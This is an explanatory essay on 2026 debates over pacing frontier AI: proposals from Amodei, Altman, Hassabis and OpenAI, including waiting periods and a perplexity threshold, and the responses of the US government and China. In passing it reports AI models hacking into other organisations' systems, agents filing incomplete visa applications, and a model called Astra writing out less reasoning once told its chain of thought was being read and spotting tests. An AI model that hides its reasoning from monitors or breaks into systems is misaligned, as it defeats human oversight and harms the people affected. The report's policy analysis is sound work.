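Anthropic changed its requests before the July incident. On 4 June it published *When AI builds itself*, which warned that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control of AI. Scientific American reports that the company also suggested "a global coordination mechanism" to slow or even pause development. Anthropic's conditions were that all the leading labs take part and that there be a credible way to show they had slowed. It offered the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model but gave few details.

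Amodei explained his change of mind that month in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic had seen this happen with its own voluntary rules, where requirements that mattered very little could take up 95% of the compliance effort. Anthropic therefore asked only that developers disclose their safety procedures and report incidents, and it supported state laws that required this. Amodei thinks Mythos showed that the risks had arrived and that disclosure was no longer enough.

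Amodei now wants the government to regulate frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. A government agency, or private testers licensed by the government, would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Amodei would limit this power to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism, though he doesn't specify them.

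Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis each published a proposal within about five weeks, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* noted how much the proposals had in common. All three men wanted outsiders to test frontier models before the public could use them, and wanted the United States to set the terms. They had not signed anything together, but in July several newspapers and politicians could point to what looked like an agreement.

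They disagreed about who should have the final say. Hassabis proposed a body like FINRA, which American stockbrokers use to regulate themselves under federal supervision. The industry would pay for it, and at first companies would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Altman preferred a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. A US-led forum would certify countries and companies, and those that broke the rules could lose access to frontier models and markets.

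Suppose a company's new model fails a test of whether it would help someone make biological weapons. Under Amodei's plan, the government could stop the release that day. Under the first version of Hassabis's plan, reviews would be voluntary, so the company could release the model anyway, although he expects the reviews to become compulsory if they work well. Under Altman's plan, the outcome would depend on whether other members of the forum were willing to punish the company, and perhaps its country.

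Altman's idea was also not new. Huxiu's *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026) points out that in May 2023 he and two colleagues had proposed an international authority that could inspect advanced systems and require audits. His position in 2026 was therefore closer to a return to his 2023 view than to a conversion, and it is the position he took in between that needs explaining.

### From the employees' letter to the November essays

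On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition to the US government. They asked Washington to help create international tools for slowing AI development in case it advanced beyond human control, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The signatories said "intense competitive pressure" kept any one lab from slowing down alone.

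Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language and he had talked to White House officials about the "need" to pace development. He wanted governments to hold the tools and make the decisions. Chief executives don't usually help their own staff ask the government for a way to restrain them, but it makes sense if Altman thinks his company would lose by restraining itself.

On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. Eighteen months earlier it had asked for a "purely voluntary" federal partnership whose members would be exempt from state laws. Altman said in October that OpenAI supported stricter regulation than before, partly because of cyber incidents and problems with models acting autonomously, according to Ynet's *דברים רעים יקרו, צריך להשלים עם זה*.

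Three days after OpenAI's call, Amodei argued for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
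3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while keeping up controls on chips.

Amodei acknowledged that some forms of the second step would be "legally challenging" and need government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and a deal to improve AI more slowly could look like such an agreement.

Altman said he agreed that pacing was needed and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Musk replied, "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* correctly treats this as support for the general argument, not for any policy. Trump dismissed the idea, but the White House Accord he and six companies signed at the end of September encouraged similar outside checks.

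Altman and Amodei agreed only in part. In an interview with Politico, Altman described OpenAI's approach as "lighter-touch" and said the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. The Daily Beast's *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation* reports that he would not give up the technology to prevent every hack and scam, but would not accept a serious risk of losing control of it either. According to Ynet, he wanted strict rules for dangerous capabilities and critical infrastructure, and more freedom elsewhere. The areas he wanted strictly regulated are close to Amodei's four dangers. The two differ more over who may use the most powerful models, because Altman rejects leaving them almost exclusively to one lab or a few in the name of safety.

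OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were preparing to open the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, an industry body similar to the one Hassabis proposed, around the end of the year. They hadn't decided whether it would test models itself or leave that to independent organisations. Anthropic had also given legislators a draft bill that would let the Commerce Department intervene in the training or use of some models. The bill would apply to models that might cause more than $1 billion in losses or kill or seriously injure 50 people, Huxiu reports, citing The Information.

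On 30 November Amodei and OpenAI each published another essay. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing more generally. He wants the law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he says complying with it shouldn't protect a company from being sued for negligence. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. Developers could raise these limits as safeguards improve.

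| Proposal | Trigger | Who checks | What is limited | Is a law required? | What it says about China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June | Training with more than a set amount of computing power | A government agency or licensed private testers | Release | Yes | Democracies should form a coalition and deny it chips |
| Hassabis, July | A frontier model nearing release | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | Nothing at first; later, access to the market | Not at first | The US should set the terms |
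| Altman, by July | Standards for certifying countries and companies | An international forum led by the US | Access to frontier models and markets | Governments would have to agree | The US should set the terms |
| Employees, July | AI beginning to advance beyond human control | Left open | The pace of development | Washington would have to act | Any slowdown should be international |
| Amodei, September | Capabilities outrunning safety work | Evaluators inside each company | The pace at which models improve | Not for the first step | Seek coordination, but keep export controls |
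| Amodei, November | Each frontier training run, release and use of a new model in research | Government or licensed testers, and evaluators inside each company | Release, and the use of new models to build others | Yes | Authoritarian states must not build AI first |
| OpenAI, November | A set level of perplexity, alongside other tests | Left open | Further gains in capability | Not mentioned | Companies must go on competing nationally; China isn't named |

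The proposals moved to earlier stages of development over the year. In June Amodei wanted rules on the release of finished models. By November he also wanted rules on how companies use models internally, because he worried about recursive self-improvement, and a model can help build its successor without being released. Rules on internal use are much harder to enforce, because a regulator can see a release from outside but needs access to the company to see how its researchers use a model.

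### Amodei's waiting period

Anthropic now waits 14 days before letting any newly trained model that advances the frontier help develop future models, though safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and to let a qualified agency extend it. The wait is meant to give people time to study a model before it helps build the next one. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account from Freedom Bunker, reports that Amodei compared it to the control rods in a nuclear reactor.

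Unlike a simple delay, a fixed wait restricts a company more as its research speeds up. Suppose a company needs six months to build a model, which then helps to build the next. A 90-day wait makes each cycle about 50% longer. If automation reduced the building time to 30 days, the same wait would make each cycle four times as long. However fast the research became, a company could complete at most about four cycles a year with a 90-day wait, six with a 60-day wait, and 26 with Anthropic's 14-day wait.

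So Anthropic's present two-week wait would hardly restrain the runaway process that Amodei fears. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he argues even a limited delay stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately, and that he says Anthropic may lengthen the wait. Two weeks is also a short time to understand a new system. METR's staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026 to measure its progress, which is close to the middle of the range of waits he wants in law.

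METR found that progress on benchmarks was about 1.9 times as fast as before, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's own AI. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended share prospectus that it had reached its own threshold for AI that substantially accelerates AI research, according to *A machine without a Sabbath*, an opinion piece in The Times of Israel. The company based that judgement on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on any model in use. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed from the published findings most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

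Even a 90-day rule would have gaps. Older models could keep working on research during the wait. Someone would have to decide which new models "advance the frontier", and a company could make many small improvements and claim that none of them did. The exemption for safety work would also cause arguments, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. These problems are why Amodei puts evaluators inside the companies. But thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

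According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei worries about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could shut it down. Amodei did ask in June for protections against arbitrary decisions. But a regulator that can extend a waiting period could badly hurt one company while its rivals continued, so Congress would need to write those protections in detail.

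### OpenAI's perplexity threshold

OpenAI proposes regulating the level of capability directly. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for this on 22 November in a post, "Perplexity and Intelligence", and Altman and Greg Brockman adopted the idea eight days later.

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, by giving every possible token a probability. To measure its perplexity, researchers show it text it hasn't seen and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities is the log-perplexity. Lower is better, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of 100% would score zero.

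The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's scores on text from its internal code. The scores correspond to the geometric average probabilities in the last column if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
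| A later model, which began to solve open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

Going from 0.76 to the last range would take about as large an improvement as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Pachocki also thinks AI could contribute to fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027, so he considers the matter urgent. He wants developers to promise not to cross an agreed limit until they reach a definite milestone in monitoring their models.

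OpenAI says the first limit should depend on monitorability, which means whether people can reliably tell what a model is doing. One important current method is to read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that when testers told Astra someone was reading its chain of thought, Astra wrote out much less of its reasoning. About half the time, Astra also recognized that it was being tested. A company that kept building stronger models while these methods were failing would know less and less about what it had built. Pachocki gives a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring as an example of a suitable milestone.

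Perplexity is a reasonable measure of progress in training, because it produces a single number and doesn't run out of questions as benchmarks do. But it would be difficult to use as a legal or contractual limit, and Pachocki admits several of the reasons. Companies' numbers aren't comparable, because they train and test on different data and divide text into tokens differently, which changes the average even on the same text. They would need a shared test set, kept secret so that nobody could train on it, and OpenAI's internal code couldn't be used to test Google's models.

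A model can also become more capable without any change in its perplexity, for example by reasoning for longer before it answers. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on which of two harnesses it used, but its ability to predict text was the same with both. If developers agreed only to limit perplexity, they would have a strong incentive to improve everything around the model. That is presumably why OpenAI wants to use other tests as well, though it doesn't name them.

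Perplexity also doesn't fit OpenAI's own principle well. The company wants to limit how intelligent AI becomes *relative to people*, but a perplexity score involves no comparison with people. A score of 0.70 doesn't show how far a model exceeds a human scientist, and OpenAI says society must decide how far a model should be allowed to. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that Pachocki did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. OpenAI has not yet proposed a limit, though it has usefully proposed a unit of measurement and published its own readings.

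### Slowing down alone

Both companies say they have already slowed some of their work. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and do more tests after it found that Astra was extremely good at hacking. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it says had "a real competitive cost". Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and Amodei says it will wait longer if its security and safety work isn't ready. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

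The companies gave something up to take these steps. Anthropic says it used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues, and it moved dozens of technical staff from improving models to safety and security. But customers would have had trouble noticing a slowdown. In the ten weeks after Amodei's September essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and, to vetted organisations, Mythos 5.2. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing." In the same period, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Google released several Gemini 4 models.

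The pauses also show how much a company will do without a law. According to 80,000 Hours, outside testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Since 2025, the company's safety framework had allowed it to relax some requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI now complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow similar standards. Altman told Fortune he would be happy to tell investors he was acting against their financial interest for the good of humanity, but that promise is hard to rely on when OpenAI's safety rules depend partly on what competitors do.

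### What remains of the national argument

The leaders still make the argument about national power. In his June essay Amodei writes that a country without powerful AI, or even just three years behind, could resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He still wants a coalition of democracies, as he did in 2024. In November he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and his first reason is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

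He gives two other reasons, that AI has great benefits and that he believes people can build it safely, so it is hard to tell how much his opposition to a pause depends on China. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support a pause if every relevant country joined. If he would, his opposition rests on the difficulty of getting China to agree and of checking that it complied, and if he wouldn't, national competition has little to do with it. Anthropic's proposal in June for a worldwide mechanism that could slow or pause development suggests that the company is at least open to such a pause.

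Amodei's aims are also in tension with his estimate of the American lead. In September he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well. In November he put America's lead over China at rarely more than six to 12 months. With a lead that short, the United States can't gain an extra year or two unless China slows down as well, whether because it agrees to, lacks chips or depends on copying American models. He therefore wants both negotiations and tighter export controls, and he supports three bills on export controls, the MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security Acts. He also thinks the present lead is long enough to allow reasonable precautions, which is more plausible for a few weeks of testing than for a year.

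OpenAI writes that countries have "a growing stake" in developing the most capable systems and that companies "must continue to compete commercially and nationally" while they work on common standards. It says it doesn't want a race that a single company wins, but it doesn't say what should happen if a Chinese developer ignores an agreed limit. American companies would then have to choose between observing the limit and competing, both of which OpenAI says are necessary.

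Altman's recent remarks are weaker evidence for the national argument than some headlines suggest. In late August, the Russian newspaper Argumenty Nedeli reported on his interview with the Washington Examiner under a headline saying that a Chinese victory in the AI race could destroy the world. The quotations in *Сэм Альтман* (2026) don't support that headline. While discussing why the public distrusts AI, Altman described other people in the field as saying that there was a 25% chance they would destroy the world, and that they would race ahead because otherwise the "bad guys" would do it first. He also admitted that the industry had explained its benefits badly. He seems to have been repeating the race argument in its least attractive form rather than endorsing it.

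In October Altman reportedly told his staff that OpenAI could not let itself fall behind (The Information, *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI, Including One Where a Single Firm*, 19 October). According to Huxiu's detailed retelling, he meant behind companies such as Anthropic, not China. He described three ways the contest might end: an international inspectorate like the IAEA, a merger of the leading labs' research, or a single company so far ahead that it could cut off everyone else's access to chips. He preferred the first and called the third "terrible". The first two need a great deal of coordination, and he said OpenAI could not give up its position while it waited for that.

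This is the race argument applied to companies a few miles apart. An American law could remove their fear of each other but not of China, so both still mention national competition when they ask for rules.

### Zuckerberg's and Huang's objections

Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang reject much of this programme because they see a different danger. On 28 July, the day of the employees' letter, Zuckerberg argued that giving many people access to "personal superintelligence" would protect them against a future controlled by a few companies and governments. When Amodei called for pacing in September, Zuckerberg answered that the labs could regulate themselves without anyone's permission and without forming a cartel.

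He has a point about responsibility. A company that thinks its next model is too dangerous can decline to release it without an agreement with its competitors, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April. But this protects the public only when companies recognise the danger and are willing to lose business over it. Amodei replies that nobody should trust large technology companies' self-regulation as a complete solution. It is hard to disagree after two of the most safety-conscious developers found over the summer that their own models had broken into other organisations' systems.

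Zuckerberg's worry about concentrated power is harder to dismiss, and his rivals share it. In September, Altman said AI could go very badly if people lost control to it or if one person or company gained too much power, according to Free Press Journal. Amodei wrote in June that neither governments nor companies could safely have full control of AI. They disagree with Zuckerberg about the remedy. Giving everyone a powerful model would prevent any one company from dominating, but it would also give the model to people who want to misuse it.

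Huang appeals to the national interest to argue against restrictions. On 24 July he said that open models give American developers and cybersecurity defenders more tools, and he persuaded Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign the letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had just roughly matched the best American models. Huang saw this as a reason for America to support its own open models. Three days later Amodei called for mandatory safety tests and tighter controls on chips and distillation, but he did not ask for a general ban on open-weight models.

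Huang's case is strongest for software. Defenders can use an open model to find and fix flaws in their own systems, and small organisations that can't get access to Mythos may have no other option. His case is weaker for biology, where Amodei notes that attackers have a strong advantage, since a new virus can't be patched the way software can. A developer also can't recall an open model after discovering it is dangerous. Testing before release therefore matters more for an open model than for a closed one, which its owner can still change or withdraw.

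Meta and Nvidia also oppose the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI because they think it would protect the three largest labs from smaller competitors, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (2026). Anthropic replies that its proposals cover only the most powerful models, so a young company wouldn't have to comply straight away. This exemption helps a start-up with a small model, but not one about to challenge the leaders, which is when a test designed by those leaders would harm competition most. The objection would be much weaker if an independent organisation wrote and ran the tests, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had still not agreed on that in October.

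## How governments have responded

The Biden administration came closer than any other government to accepting the whole race argument. The Trump administration continued to describe AI as a race and accepted much of the industry's case against regulation, although some of its advisers denied that AGI was near. In Congress, some of the members who take company leaders' forecasts most seriously want to stop AI development altogether.

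| Who | Is AGI or superintelligence near? | Will the leader gain lasting power? | What they did or want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden administration | Senior officials increasingly thought so | Yes | Chip controls on China, reporting of large training runs |
| Trump administration | Its members disagree | Trump says there will be a winner and a loser | Lighter rules, a voluntary safety accord, talks with China |
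| Senator Bernie Sanders and his allies | Yes | They worry more that nobody will control it | A pause, a ban on superintelligence, cooperation with China |
| Chinese government | Its plans speak only of exploring general AI | It objects to talk of confrontation | Talks with Washington, open-weight models, wider use of AI |

### Chip controls and the belief in AGI

In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created and Eric Schmidt chaired, warned that the United States was not ready to compete with China. It recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI and tighter controls on chip-making equipment. Transformer traces the commission's influence through people who later worked for President Biden. One of them was Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford, worked at the commission and then helped prepare the chip controls of October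 2022.

The prospect of AGI became a serious concern for key members of the administration only after ChatGPT came out, a month after those controls. The Commerce Department had justified the controls by citing Chinese weapons and surveillance, so an official who had never thought about AGI could have supported them. Belief in AGI is therefore a better explanation for why the administration kept tightening the controls in 2023 and 2024 than for why it introduced them. Transformer quotes Axios reporters as saying that by January 2025, every background conversation with Biden's senior officials "came back to China".

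The Biden administration also acted on the forecast at home. If very powerful AI might arrive within a few years, the government had good reason to find out who was training it and what their tests had found. Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report both. Amodei now asks for a similar combination of holding China back and monitoring American developers.

Some of this thinking came from groups funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. They included two of the think tanks that advised the administration and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in government offices. The foundation had also given OpenAI $30 million, and its former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. Trump's advisers had ties too, mostly to investors. Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, Michael Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale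 AI, and David Sacks had invested in Meta, Amazon and xAI. These connections help explain which arguments each president heard, but they don't make either set of arguments wrong.

### A race without AGI

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, and it calls for removing regulatory barriers, building data centres faster, discouraging state AI laws and buying more AI for the government, especially the military. But it also tells agencies to test frontier models for national security risks and to look for ways of checking where exported chips end up.

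Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". He could still support the plan because it reaches the same conclusion without relying on imminent AGI. According to its introduction, the country with the largest AI ecosystem sets the world's standards and collects the economic and military benefits. Businesses that build their products on one country's chips and models will find it expensive to switch, so early sales lead to later ones. By this reasoning, rules that slow American companies lose them customers, even if AI never gets much better than it is today.

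Deregulation is easier to defend without the forecast of superintelligence. The forecast gives governments a reason to hurry but also to be careful, since a system that could defeat any army might also escape its developers' control. An official who doesn't expect superintelligence can still argue for speed on commercial grounds and ignore most of the danger.

However, if AI is a contest for market share, much less is at stake. Airbus took a large part of the airliner market from Boeing, which hurt Boeing and some American towns, but the United States did not lose its independence. In a contest like that, a few weeks of safety testing might cost some sales and not much more. But Trump said in September 2026 that the contest would produce "a winner and a loser", and that there would probably be no prize for the runner-up, as IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports.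 He is describing a decisive strategic advantage, which the argument about market share does not support.

### Blocking models without a law

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that let companies decide whether the government should review their new models. That month the White House also banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for about two weeks because it feared that users could get around the safeguards against hacking. According to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026), the administration had to rely on export control law because the country had no AI safety law. The administration intervened again over OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

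The administration still publicly opposed anything like a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for AI, but officials privately admitted that a completely hands-off approach was untenable, according to Axios. The administration's actions are better evidence than these anonymous remarks. The White House had twice restricted or delayed frontier models, using roughly the power Amodei wanted Congress to create, but without a published test that companies could prepare for. A two-week delay is also longer than any required by the main state laws. The concern that rules will slow American developers therefore applies to this kind of improvised ban too.

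In August, after leaving his White House post, Sacks attacked the proposals for a permanent testing body. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that models would wait in line to be tested. *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026), from the partisan site Freedom Bunker, reproduces his remarks, including "China's gonna win if we do this." He pointed out that the FDA and the Federal Aviation Administration take years to approve new products.

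Sacks was right that the body Demis Hassabis had proposed would not be truly self-regulating, since it would answer to the government and its reviews might become compulsory. His comparison with the FDA is less convincing. New drugs take years largely because patient trials take years, whereas Hassabis had suggested that companies submit models up to 30 days before release. Reviews could still be delayed if there were too few testers. Congress could prevent such delays from holding up releases by letting a company release its model if the testers missed a deadline, but a dangerous model might then be released before an overworked agency had finished testing it.

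### The clash of September 2026

When Amodei called for pacing on 12 September, he wrote that within six to 12 months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. Trump, who was in Ireland that weekend, told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said. According to the headline of Stanciuc (2026), *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, he described those who wanted a slowdown as a negative force.

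His slogan is hard to argue with because it doesn't specify what winning means, when the race ends or what the loser loses. A supporter of Amodei could accept it and add that nobody wins by building something they can't control.

Trump at first said that he wouldn't downplay people's concerns about the dangers of AI and that it would do more good than bad. But on 14 September he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026). He also wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. Later that day he phoned Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles and put the call on speaker. Trump called the warnings "a hoax" and said the robots were not going to take over the world.

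Trump explained his suspicion by asking when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them if the government enforced it strongly. Sacks was suspicious for nearly the opposite reason, saying that Amodei's proposal smacked of regulatory capture. These objections conflict, because rules that would ruin Anthropic are unlikely to also entrench it. If the rules would entrench Anthropic, that would answer Trump's question about why it asked for them.

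Sacks had the more serious argument of the two. On 13 September he wrote that he would support any company that found its unreleased models frightening enough to slow down, but that it should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Legally, he is right. Altman partly agreed, saying that same evening that OpenAI would welcome federal rules but didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before starting. But Sacks's argument has the same weakness as Zuckerberg's, that a company slowing down alone may lose business to a less careful one. The companies wanted some assurance about what their rivals would do, and the lack of it was a bigger obstacle than any need for permission.

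Sacks added that the motive wasn't purely altruistic, since developers face enormous lawsuits if their products enable a damaging cyberattack. That is probably part of the explanation, but it doesn't count against the warnings, because a company has reason to fear such lawsuits only if its models could do the damage.

Sacks went further and suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose warning had helped to start the debate (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Coxon had written that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives", criticism that a company about to sell shares to the public would be unlikely to commission.

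Vice President JD Vance was more cautious than Trump or Sacks. He said the administration was concerned about AI and wanted to regulate it "smartly". But he also said that companies begging the government to regulate them felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". His remark did not rule out the agreement that followed two weeks later.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

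Each company promises four layers of oversight:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and any tendency to break into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

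The Accord states that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is close to what Sacks had told Amodei. It adopts a version of the first step in Amodei's September plan, outside evaluation, but doesn't promise evaluators permanent access like an employee's. It has no equivalent of his second step, limits on the pace of progress. The signatories will meet to agree on standards, and they concede that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

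Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. It also doesn't name a common auditor or set a single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so each company can choose its own auditor. Companies choose their financial auditors too, but those auditors have to follow detailed standards and can lose their licences. Still, Trump signed the agreement two weeks after calling the warnings a hoax, and it treats models hacking into other systems as a risk worth auditing.

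On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allows, and asked for a federal definition within 60 days. "The word super is the best word of all," he said. The administration's own adviser had dismissed the idea that AGI was imminent, but it now used the name of something more advanced than AGI for products already on sale. When Trump says that America leads the world in superintelligence, he means today's chatbots and agents, not machines that greatly exceed the best humans. A law banning "super intelligence" in this sense would ban ChatGPT, and the change also makes official statements about the race harder to interpret.

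### Clayton's task force

Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. The group will consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has 120 days to report, until about the beginning of February 2027. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members and Sacks as an outside participant. The report must cover AI risks and standards for advanced models, as well as the possible consequences of excessive regulation.

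At its first meeting, the task force asked the president's science advisers to examine risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", according to *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), published by the conservative site RedState. Amodei lists similar dangers but adds automated AI research.

Clayton sounded much less dismissive than the president. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he says of AI products that hack into websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." He was considering a legal duty to report such incidents, and cited Anthropic's agents, which had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. A reporting duty would be a modest change, because SB 53 already requires similar reports in California. A federal version would mostly give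 the federal government information that California may already have, although it could cover more kinds of incident.

Two House Democrats doubted that the task force would achieve much. Lori Trahan said it lacked authority from Congress, and Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or only publicity. On 5 November the Justice Department created a separate Super Intelligence Task Force to protect American AI from foreign states, criminals and fraudsters (Engadget, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). The administration has more readily recognized these dangers, which come from people misusing AI, than the danger of losing control of AI.

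After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the Accord's signers had agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and each "will aim" to have its board committee meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but they won't learn much about whether its controls work unless someone publishes the auditor's findings, and the announcement didn't mention publication.

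### Talks with China

In the spring of 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded to calls for international cooperation by writing that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country except the United States set the global standard. By the autumn he was promoting talks with Beijing. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that at a summit in Washington in September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up what the White House calls a Super Intelligence Dialogue, due to meet by November, and a channel for reporting urgent AI incidents. Beijing called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (Anadolu Agency, 2026).

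Bessent said before the next summit that the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and let each side warn the other of serious incidents (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). These aims don't require either country to slow down, so they fall far short of the coordination on pace that Amodei wanted, but they also require little trust. A warning about a runaway agent would save the other government from having to guess whether it was under attack.

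Presidents Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, for the third time in a year. Xi said their countries should work together to ensure AI "remains under human control", according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The details of the incident channel were still to come that day (Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*).

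The main result was an agreement on military AI, which AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports from Bessent's account. He described it in two ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The second version allows much more, because a drone choosing its own target might not count as a major action. Neither side can easily check what the other's weapons do. Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so this agreement extends an existing promise more than it starts a new kind of cooperation.

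On the same day, Trump told the other leaders at the summit that America opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)). The positions are consistent if he accepts bilateral promises about particular dangers but rejects any international body with power over American companies. That would rule out Altman's proposed forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, at least if it had authority over the United States.

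The administration also moved towards Anthropic's position on chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Anthropic had asked the Senate for action on remote access a year earlier. But the new rules came four days after Huang resigned over his relationship with an alleged Chinese spy, so the scandal may have influenced the decision more than Anthropic's argument did.

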